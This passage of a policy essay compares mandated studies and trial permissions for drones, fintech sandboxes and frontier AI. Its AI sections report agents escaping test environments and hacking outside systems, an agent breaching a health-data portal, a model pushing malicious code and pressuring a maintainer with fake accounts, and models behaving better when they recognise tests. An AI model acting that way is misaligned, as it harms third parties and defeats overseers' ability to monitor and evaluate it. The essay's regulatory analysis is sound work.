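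The method also needs data the FAA did not have. In 2014 pilots were reporting about 25 sightings a month of drones or model aircraft near their own aircraft, and the FAA had no formal system for tracking these reports. It also could not tell whether government agencies with permits were reporting every incident. Reported drone sightings since 2014 eventually passed 6,000, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, but officials could not verify that small drones were involved in most of them. The FAA may well have been overestimating the danger, but these reports were not enough to establish whether it was.

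Congress had asked for advice on a method that could have led to stricter rules as well as looser ones. The method favors using a drone instead of a ladder, but it would count against flying one over a packed stadium, where a falling drone is much more likely to hit somebody. But Congress ordered the study to make approval easier, and did not ask where the FAA was being too lenient.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

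Most deliveries and long inspections are practical only if the drone can leave its operator's sight. The main difficulty since the 2012 act has been avoiding other aircraft. Pilots must "see and avoid" them, and a drone has no pilot on board to look out. In 2014, experts told the inspector general's office that the most pressing unsolved technical challenge was technology to detect and avoid other aircraft. FAA officials later said that drones would need this technology before they could routinely fly out of sight.

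Meanwhile, the FAA approved such flights individually. It had granted more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025, and each operator had to explain how it would avoid other aircraft. Most operators relied on ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft works out its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second. A receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal, and the operator or the drone's software steers the drone away.

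An ADS-B receiver cannot detect an aircraft that is not broadcasting. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters often aren't required to broadcast, and they may fly at the same heights as drones. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect them, but extra equipment adds weight, and microphones work best in quiet, remote places. Private pilots' representatives told GAO that the safest approach for now was to combine ADS-B with another sensor. If the waiver flights have been safe, that is mostly evidence that drones can avoid aircraft that broadcast.

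In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would require drones flying out of their operator's sight to detect and avoid other aircraft. Small drones must currently yield to every other aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would sometimes have to yield to the drone. This change would not apply near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

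The proposal fits the evidence that drones are best at avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position. But drones are least able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, and the proposal deals with this partly by putting a duty on the pilots of those aircraft, who may not be able to detect the drones either. Small drones are hard to see, and the FAA generally bars or limits their use of ADS-B to broadcast because signals from so many drones could overload the system.

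The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wanted to keep the existing right-of-way rules and require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it was broadcasting. Crop-duster pilots also had reason to worry, because they encountered more drones in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. The FAA reopened public comment on the issue in January 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, some commenters considered it essential that all crewed aircraft at low altitude broadcast their position, and many were interested in cheaper, portable devices for doing so.

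The FAA eventually wants drones and other aircraft to communicate in both directions, using technology that industry has not yet developed. In February 2026 the auditors found that the agency had not set out who should do what, or by when, and the Transportation Department agreed that it should. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the FAA funded projects on detecting and avoiding aircraft, satellite communications and traffic management. That research may help companies comply with the rule, but it started too late to inform the version under review.

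Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed it and that the rule was still under review the next morning. An industry association called for immediate publication, saying operators had built their plans around the deadline. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the rule could transform emergency response, inspection and logistics, but that much depends on getting its safety design right.

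### Whether anyone was looking for reasons to stop

The best defense of the drone research is that a regulator that starts with a ban should mostly loosen its rules as it learns, if the technology is any good. A company with weak evidence did not get a waiver, and no legislature had to pass a law to stop it. Flights beyond the operator's sight still need individual permission more than fourteen years after the act, partly because drones still can't reliably avoid other aircraft. This counts as delaying permission for lack of evidence, although the constraint came from the FAA's existing powers, not from the studies that Congress ordered.

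The defense is weaker once a general rule is in force. The FAA no longer sees a safety case from every operator, so it can't refuse a company because its evidence is weak. Somebody has to look for harm from drones that are already flying. The test sites were poorly placed to do this because companies paid for much of their work, and many of those companies wanted fewer restrictions. The research could be one-sided even if no company hid a bad result, because companies could choose not to have certain questions studied.

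The FAA could find problems when it looked for them. In July 2012, it ran a simulation meant to strain the air traffic system by adding four drones to the traffic at small and medium-sized airports. Controllers' workload increased, more aircraft abandoned their landings, and the researchers concluded that flying several drones at once around such airports was not yet feasible.

Congress could have asked for the same kind of search in the test program without giving up on integration. The FAA already had records of accidents and the conditions in which they happened. The act could have required the agency to report which kinds of flight went wrong most often, and either restrict them or explain why it had not, before the general rule took effect.

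## Who takes part in the trial, and who judges it? Financial technology

Companies that used the FAA's drone test sites largely chose what to study. In a regulatory sandbox, companies serve real customers under relaxed rules. The regulator chooses the companies and usually judges afterward whether the sandbox worked. More than fifty countries have introduced sandboxes for financial technology, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024).

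### The UK sandbox

Most companies need authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before they can offer financial services in the United Kingdom. In June 2016 the FCA opened a sandbox where companies could try new products on a small scale, usually with a restricted authorization. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how it worked:

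1. **Entry.** A firm had to show that its product was for the UK market, was genuinely new, could benefit consumers, needed a sandbox test and was ready for one.
2. **Planning.** An FCA case officer helped the firm design the test and its safeguards. The firm also needed an exit plan, so that it could stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.
3. **Testing.** The firm served real customers, up to the volume in its plan. The FCA ran two six-month test periods a year.
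4. **Reporting.** The firm sent the FCA a final report on the results.
5. **Exit.** The firm sought full authorization to sell more widely, or closed the product down.

The FCA fitted the safeguards to each product. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost.

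In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those had tested or were testing a product. Banks also influenced who could take part by refusing accounts to several firms, especially those using the ledger technology behind digital currencies. Some could not run their tests as planned. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test.

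The FCA thought the first year had gone well. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving toward a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. About a third had significantly changed their business model because of what they learned. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product.

Most of these measures are about how the companies fared. The FCA reported that every test had followed its standard customer safeguards, but it did not count complaints or the customers who lost money. It also said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the sandbox's effect on competition.

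Some tests produced evidence about customers. A large firm and a technology company tried a product that suggested when people could afford to move money into savings, and its users saved significantly more than a comparison group. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm calculated that its rates were 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. These results are useful, but six months is too short to find out whether a borrower will default or whether pension advice was good.

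In a survey described in Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), companies broadly supported the scheme but had trouble finding customers for their tests. They also wanted more clarity about when they would leave it.

### What the fundraising study measured

The FCA's 40% figure does not show whether the sandbox helped firms raise money, since promising firms might have found investors anyway. Cornelli and colleagues tried to answer that question in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), first published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

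Firms entered the sandbox in successive rounds, so the study compares changes in funding between firms that had already entered and firms that had not yet done so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early entrants raised £1 million each in the year before they entered and £1.3 million in the year after. Over the same two years, similar firms still outside went from £1 million to £1.13 million. The early entrants' funding was then about 15% higher (1.3 / 1.13) than it would have been if it had followed the same trend as the others'.

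The researchers' actual estimate was also 15%. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising any capital by about 50% in relative terms, so a 10% chance would become 15%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and patented more. In VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, the researchers suggest that the sandbox helped by giving investors more information about the firms and reducing regulatory costs.

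Comparing early entrants with later ones is better than comparing them with firms that never got in, because the FCA approved both groups. But a firm might apply just when it is ready to grow and is already talking to investors, in which case it would have raised some of the money without the sandbox.

A bigger limitation for anyone judging the permission is that the study measured benefits to companies but not harm to customers. A lender that profited by overcharging customers might raise money easily and survive for years. The researchers could study fundraising because a commercial database, PitchBook, records it. An outsider studying customers' losses would have needed records that the firms and the FCA held.

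### Arizona's sandbox

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2434* (2018) created the first state sandbox in the United States. The attorney general runs it and can admit a company for 24 months without the usual state license. A company can serve up to 10,000 people, or 17,500 if it shows that its capital and management are adequate. It must tell customers that the product is a temporary test that the state does not endorse, and explain how to complain.

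If a company does nothing, its permission ends after two years and it must stop offering the product immediately. It can ask for up to another year, but only while it pursues a license, and it must report on its progress every three months. The attorney general can also remove a company for suspected fraud, and the company cannot appeal through the state's normal process for agency decisions.

The law is much weaker on evidence. Companies must keep their records and report a failed test or a data breach. The attorney general may inspect the records and demand regular reports, but the law does not specify what question the tests should address, and it keeps the records from the public. Once a year, the attorney general must publish a description of the sandbox's results as the seventh item in a report on housing discrimination. The office's general *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does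 not mention the sandbox.

*Sandbox Alumni*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, lists 13 past participants and their dates, but no results. Four left exactly two years after entering, one stayed 40 days longer, and eight left before two years were up. The list does not record whether they got licenses, ran out of customers or gave up.

One of the 13, MO Technologies, offered cash advances that it described as interest-free, with a single charge of 4.99% on each. That charge was equivalent to an annual rate of about 60% for a customer who repaid after a month, and about 5% for one who took a year. Whether this was a good deal depends on how quickly people repaid and how often they borrowed again. The company must have had this information, and the attorney general could have asked for it, but the public list doesn't include it.

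In a press release three years after the launch, the Arizona Attorney General's Office presented Verdigris, a company developing financial services for people without bank accounts, as evidence that the sandbox was working. The office chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence about the other twelve companies.

Interest in the scheme seems to have faded. Eight of the listed companies entered in 2018 or 2019. *Sandbox Participants*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, lists one current participant, which started in March 2023, and neither list includes a later entrant.

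Legislators have widened the law without waiting for published results. They amended it in 2019, a year after it took effect. The Arizona Legislature's *HB 2906* (2025) shows that by 2025 the law covered non-financial innovations too, and that the attorney general could raise the cap on customers for a company seeking a license. The bill would have added digital assets to the sandbox's name and its definition of innovation. The governor vetoed it in April 2025, and had vetoed a similar bill on blockchain, the technology behind most digital currencies, the year before. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2906*, she cited operational, legal and accounting problems that county treasurers had raised. The summary of her reasons includes nothing learned from the tests.

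The scheme ends on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews it. Legislators will then have ten years of experience to draw on, but from only 14 listed companies, and the public will have seen little evidence about how those companies' customers fared.

### Upstart

In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, an online lender. Upstart decided who could borrow, and at what price, using machine learning and information that credit reports usually leave out. Such a model might discriminate by accident, for instance by relying on facts that correlate with race. The CFPB said in the letter that its staff had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its applicants, its decisions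 and its efforts to protect consumers.

The CFPB published some results in August 2019. They compared Upstart's model with a hypothetical one that used traditional data:

- Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual rate on approved loans was 16% lower, according to AFSA's *CFPB Releases Outcomes from Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting*.
- It approved people with fairly low credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, and people with incomes below $50,000 were 13% more likely, as regreport.info's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) reports.
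- The CFPB found no disparities affecting minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan.

Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit* describes the findings as coming from Upstart's testing of its own data. Upstart then attributed the results to the regulator, announcing that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27% more borrowers.

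Upstart's results may well be accurate, since the company would have taken a serious risk by misleading an agency that could sue it. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the hypothetical traditional model used for comparison. A lender can make its own model look good by comparing it with a crude one, and real lenders may already do better than the traditional model in the test.

The finding that every tested racial and ethnic group benefited is also weaker than it sounds, because gaps between groups could still have grown. Suppose, as an invented example, that the traditional model approved 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. If approvals rose by 27% in both groups, the new rates would be 50.8% and 25.4%. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would grow from 20 to 25.4 percentage points. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the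 new model should be compared with the old one or with the fairest model that predicts repayment equally well.

The CFPB gave Upstart a new letter in November 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many variables to its model, and the CFPB wanted time to review them. Upstart asked the CFPB to terminate the letter to avoid waiting, and the CFPB did in June.

Upstart kept lending, because it had never needed the letter to operate. The letter had offered some protection from enforcement. When Upstart wanted to change its model faster than the CFPB could study it, the company could give up both the protection and the supervision. The CFPB could still investigate Upstart under its ordinary powers, but Upstart was no longer committed to reporting regularly on the model.

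### Studies that Congress ordered

Congress has also ordered studies of new financial products. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required the Government Accountability Office to study lending between individuals through websites such as Prosper and LendingClub. The office had a year to report on how the federal government should regulate this business, and it finished in July 2011, about two weeks early.

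At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission protected the people lending money, while other agencies protected the borrowers. The auditors described advantages and drawbacks of keeping this division and of giving one agency responsibility for both groups, but recommended neither. Congress left the division in place, and no rule changed as a result of the report.

This answered Congress's question competently and on time. Congress had asked which agency should be in charge, as did many of the state studies of self-driving cars. It had not asked how often people lost money or what result would justify restricting the websites.

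The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, set up a federal system for approving issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that people can redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold safe reserves worth at least as much as the tokens they have issued. The act takes effect no later than January 2027 and orders studies of two dangers.

The first is about stablecoins that rely on another token from the same creator to hold their value. When people lost confidence in one of these, TerraUSD, in May 2022, it and its supporting token collapsed, and investors lost about $40 billion. The act gave the Treasury a year, until July 2026, to report on such coins, including their reserves, their algorithms and what their promoters tell customers. An earlier House bill, the STABLE Act, had combined a study with a two-year ban on creating new coins of this kind. The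 final law kept only the study, so a late or alarming report does not trigger any restriction on issuers.

The second study covers the stablecoins that the act does authorize. Regulators must examine what would happen if an issuer went bankrupt, including whether its customers could get all their money back. They have until July 2028, at least eighteen months after the system takes effect. Meanwhile, customers will be relying on bankruptcy protections that Congress has asked regulators to check for gaps. The act already gives customers priority over other creditors, but if the study finds that this priority does not work in practice, Congress will have to pass another law to fix it. By then, many more people may hold the coins.

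### Careful firms and the rest of the market

A trial can go well because the product is safe, because the regulator chose good companies, or because it watched them closely. The following example uses invented numbers to separate these effects.

Suppose 100 companies want to sell a new kind of loan, each with the same number of customers. Thirty are careful and would harm 1% of their customers. The other seventy are careless and would harm 10%. A regulator screens the applicants and admits nine careful companies and one careless one. Without supervision, these ten would harm 1.9% of their customers. Close supervision would halve that to 0.95%.

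The trial looks like a success, so the legislature lets all 100 companies sell the loan without screening or supervision. They harm 7.3% of their customers, nearly eight times the rate in the trial, even though nobody falsified anything. If the regulator had stopped screening but kept supervising just as closely, the rate would have been 3.65%, still almost four times the trial's rate.

Companies also choose whether to apply. One that expects to fail a security review, or plans to deceive its customers, will probably not apply to a scheme that assigns it a case officer. Those that enter have a strong reason to behave well for two years, since they need the regulator's approval to continue.

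Some dangers also appear only at scale. If a company serves 10,000 people and none suffers a serious loss, the formula RAND used for self-driving cars shows only that the rate of such losses is probably below about 1 in 3,300. A stablecoin with 10,000 holders could work perfectly for years because they may never have a reason to all sell at once. TerraUSD's collapse did so much damage partly because so many people owned it.

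Supporters of sandboxes can reply that close supervision is the benefit. An article in The Arizona Banker (2019) argues that the attorney general's office engages with sandbox companies far more than licensing agencies do, which lets it monitor their tests closely. The UK safeguards are good evidence for this. A customer whose money transfer failed would get a refund, and extra capital backed the guarantee that a family's house would sell. These customers were better protected than they would have been if the same firms had launched without such conditions.

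The reply is stronger because neither scheme automatically opens the market to everybody. A British firm needs full authorization when it leaves the sandbox, and an Arizona company needs whatever license the law normally requires. If those requirements are demanding, the regulator keeps screening firms after the trial, and the trial may be a reasonable guide to what follows. Selection becomes a serious problem when lawmakers cite a sandbox's good record to relax the rules for companies that would never have been admitted.

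Intensive supervision is also hard to extend to a whole market. The FCA assigned a case officer to each firm when there were only a few dozen, but it could not easily do the same for thousands. If customers' protection depends on that attention, they lose some protection when the firm grows.

A regulator can reduce this problem by recording what its safeguards catch. In one UK test, software produced financial advice and sent it straight to the customer, with a warning not to act until a qualified adviser had confirmed it was suitable. The adviser protected customers and also had a chance to see every mistake the software made. If the FCA published how often advisers overruled the software, and how much the bad advice would have cost, outsiders could estimate what would happen once firms stopped paying for the adviser's check.

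## What carries over to frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none of the three states requires a company to get permission before releasing a new model. Like Florida's first law on self-driving cars, these laws apply to something that was already legal. They require companies to assess their own models and report certain harms. An alarming report would have no effect unless someone with the power to stop the model chose to act.

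### What the states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and how they respond to the results. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

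A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois borrowed most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), describes New York's law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's.

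| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
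| What comes out later | Anonymized yearly report to lawmakers, from January 2027 | Anonymized report to lawmakers, from January 2028 | Redacted yearly audit by an outside party, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Outsiders will see little of the evidence. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Few companies build frontier models, so an official who wants to keep a company anonymous may have to leave out most of what happened.

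All three states rely on fines. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model, and neither law firm's summary lists such a power in the other two states. California's largest fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company big enough to face it. The nearest thing to a trigger is the company's own framework, because a company that promises in it not to release a model above some level of danger risks a fine if it does. But the company chooses the level, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

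New York's legislators had proposed a stronger law that would have stopped companies deploying models that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Wiley's summary of the final law lists no such ban. The final amendment also cut the largest fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

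Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, so a company could pass with a dangerous model if it described the model honestly. The FDA's "fulfilled" label has the same limitation. An audit would still make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it had run tests.

California also ordered a study of its own law. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way, those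 models fall outside the incident reporting rules, which makes an update urgent.

Defenders of SB 53 present it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies must disclose what they know, and officials must check it. That is a sensible first step if the legislature later uses what it learns, but nothing in the law requires it to.

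### Powers in Brussels and Washington

The EU can go further than the states. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A bad finding could therefore lead the Commission to end a permission, but would not end it automatically.

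The first test of these powers may come soon. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The US federal government relies on access to models before their release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to thirty days before public release, as Habtoor Research explains. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

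Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone as a result. The models became available again on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved a wide release on 8 July.

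So the government can remove a frontier model from the market almost at once, without a study or a new law. California's motor vehicle department took three weeks to suspend Cruise after the crash in San Francisco. But the department gave its reasons, while outsiders could not tell what danger the administration had found in June or what had changed by July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it had more to do with a long feud between the administration and Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the action may have been legitimate but objects to a president having that much power without published rules or court review.

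The administration reportedly finished its framework for access in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves it unclear which models the framework covers and even who may read it. Outsiders don't know whether companies have to report anything after release or what finding would make the government object, so a company that wants to avoid a repeat of what happened in June has to guess.

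### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have been able to see much of what the companies see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

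OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Placing evaluators inside the company deals with a problem in most of the earlier cases, where the people judging a technology depended on what its maker chose to show them. An evaluator who works there can notice a test that staff ran and never wrote up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have a regulator's powers, and a bank can't choose its examiners. The AI evaluators are there by agreement, and no official has to respond to their findings. A company that expected a damning report could decline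 to invite anybody, which is the same selection problem as in a regulatory sandbox.

Outside testing can still change what a company does. Before OpenAI's new arrangement, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had deep access for three weeks to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The timing does not prove that the test caused the change, but the researchers did find a specific gap that OpenAI could close.

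### Harm that is hard to count

Regulators could learn about gene therapies and self-driving cars partly because they could count deaths and crashes. To count the harms of frontier AI, officials first have to define an incident. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds:

- Somebody gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this leads to death or injury.
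- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a company does not have to report the theft of its model weights until somebody gets hurt, by which time the thief may have had the model for months.

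The definition would probably also have excluded an incident in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion of damage, so California could have required a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to an office in California, and the law has no provision for telling a foreign government.

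Catastrophes will also, we hope, be too rare for a government to estimate their risk by counting them. Suppose that companies run 20 frontier models for a year each and none causes a catastrophe. Using the formula RAND applied to self-driving cars, a government could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe is below about 14% per model per year. It would want to establish a much lower limit. The calculation also treats the models as independent, but they may share the same flaws because companies train them in similar ways.

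The best reply is that smaller failures are common enough to study. Agents have already broken into outside databases, and Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent. Aviation investigators learn a lot from near misses, and AI regulators could too if companies had to report them. LawAI, a legal research organization, considers voluntary reporting insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. Regulators would also need to know how much work the agents had done, just as they need mileage for cars. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much work their agents do.

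Near misses are more useful for estimating some risks than others. An agent that keeps entering systems without permission leaves evidence. But someone who uses a model to help design a biological weapon may cause no visible incident until the weapon exists, so counting past incidents would be a poor way to estimate that risk. Regulators would have to rely on tests of what the model can do.

### Getting a model back

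Anthropic could withdraw the models in June because it ran them on computers it controlled, so switching off access stopped people from using them. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug, which may be in thousands of pharmacies.

Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that companies lose control of an open-weight model once they let anyone download its weights. Users can keep copies, change them and pass them on. A trigger that ended the permission would stop the company from offering new downloads, but it would not remove existing copies. A law that authorized an open-weight model for three years would therefore mostly be a permanent authorization.

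Khawam argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. A large model needs a lot of computing power to run, so a government could also act against businesses that host it for others. These measures would reduce use without ending it, and would be least effective against the determined attackers a government would most want to stop. American officials may have trouble going much further, because Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left them only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

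That is a strong reason to study an open-weight model before its release. Some of the evidence may already exist. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so by the time a developer is ready to publish weights with a given ability, people have been using closed models with that ability for a while. A regulator could look at what went wrong with those models before deciding whether to allow the release. This method would miss dangers that arise only when users can remove a model's safeguards. It also would not bind developers in other countries, and the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese.

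### Studies of models that companies have replaced

Terumo had eight years to show that HeartSheet worked, and the product stayed essentially the same throughout. A frontier model, by contrast, may be out of date within months. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely in July 2026. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried one of them on its hardest simulated company network, the model never broke in. By 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed.

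Even a careful, accurate study of GPT-5.6's hacking ability would have given a badly wrong picture of what OpenAI's customers could soon use. New York's first report to lawmakers, due in January 2028, may similarly describe incidents involving models that hardly anyone still uses.

One solution is to study a company's methods for containing agents, securing weights and checking for misuse, which carry over at least in part from one release to the next. METR did this when it tested OpenAI's monitoring. Regulators can also run the same tests on every new model, as the UK institute does with its simulated networks. Each result soon goes out of date, but a series of results shows how fast an ability is growing and gives some warning of what the next model may do.

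If permission applied to the company instead of the model, a developer with poor monitoring could lose the right to release anything new until it fixed the problem, and replacing the model would not reset the process. But a company's good record would be weaker evidence of safety when a new model could do something dangerous that none of its predecessors could.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when researchers are watching, unlike a heart patient's transplanted cells. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said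 they were being tested.

The newer models may have been better behaved, or just better at spotting tests. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks of some kind, but in only 1% of those it believes to be tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave at a rate of:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

That is less than a third of the true rate. Suppose its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 95% of tests. The measured rate falls to 1.45%, so the new model looks about twice as safe although it is no safer.

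The law can make this harder to detect. Under SB 53, companies don't have to report a model's deception as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exemption is reasonable, because a company that had to report every such result might stop running the tests. But it means officials hear about deception through incident reports only when it happens outside those tests.

Evaluators can respond by studying real use, where a model has no test to recognize. They could sample records of what agents did, or replay real tasks so closely that the model can't tell the replay from real use. Some evidence about a model's behavior may be available only once it is doing real work, which is a better argument for authorizing first than most of those made for cars or drones. Use inside the company can supply part of that evidence before the public gets the model. But the companies hold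 the records, many of which contain private information about customers or staff, so an embedded evaluator is probably better placed to study them than a legislature or a university.

Even with older technologies, companies knew when they were being studied and could change their behavior. Firms in a regulatory sandbox, for example, had good reason to behave well while a case officer was watching. Unlike a drug, an AI model might also be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better as a result, even if everyone at the company is honest.

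### Danger before release

Mandated studies usually start when the public gets access to the product. With frontier AI, some of the danger may come earlier, while the developer is testing a model or using it to write code and do research. The agents that prompted the EU's inquiries had escaped from test environments. The UK institute's test reached a real software project because the model had internet access, though the institute says no harm resulted.

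The strictest parts of the current rules apply at release. Under SB 53, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments only when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Federal access also appears, from public information, to depend on an upcoming release. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts companies' internal testing beyond the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a company could avoid much of the law by using its most dangerous model only internally.

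The states have partly closed this gap. California's incident reports cover internal use, and developers there must send summaries of their internal risk assessments. Illinois requires such summaries too (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). But the usual schedule in California is every three months, which is already a long time when companies replace models so quickly, and a developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable.

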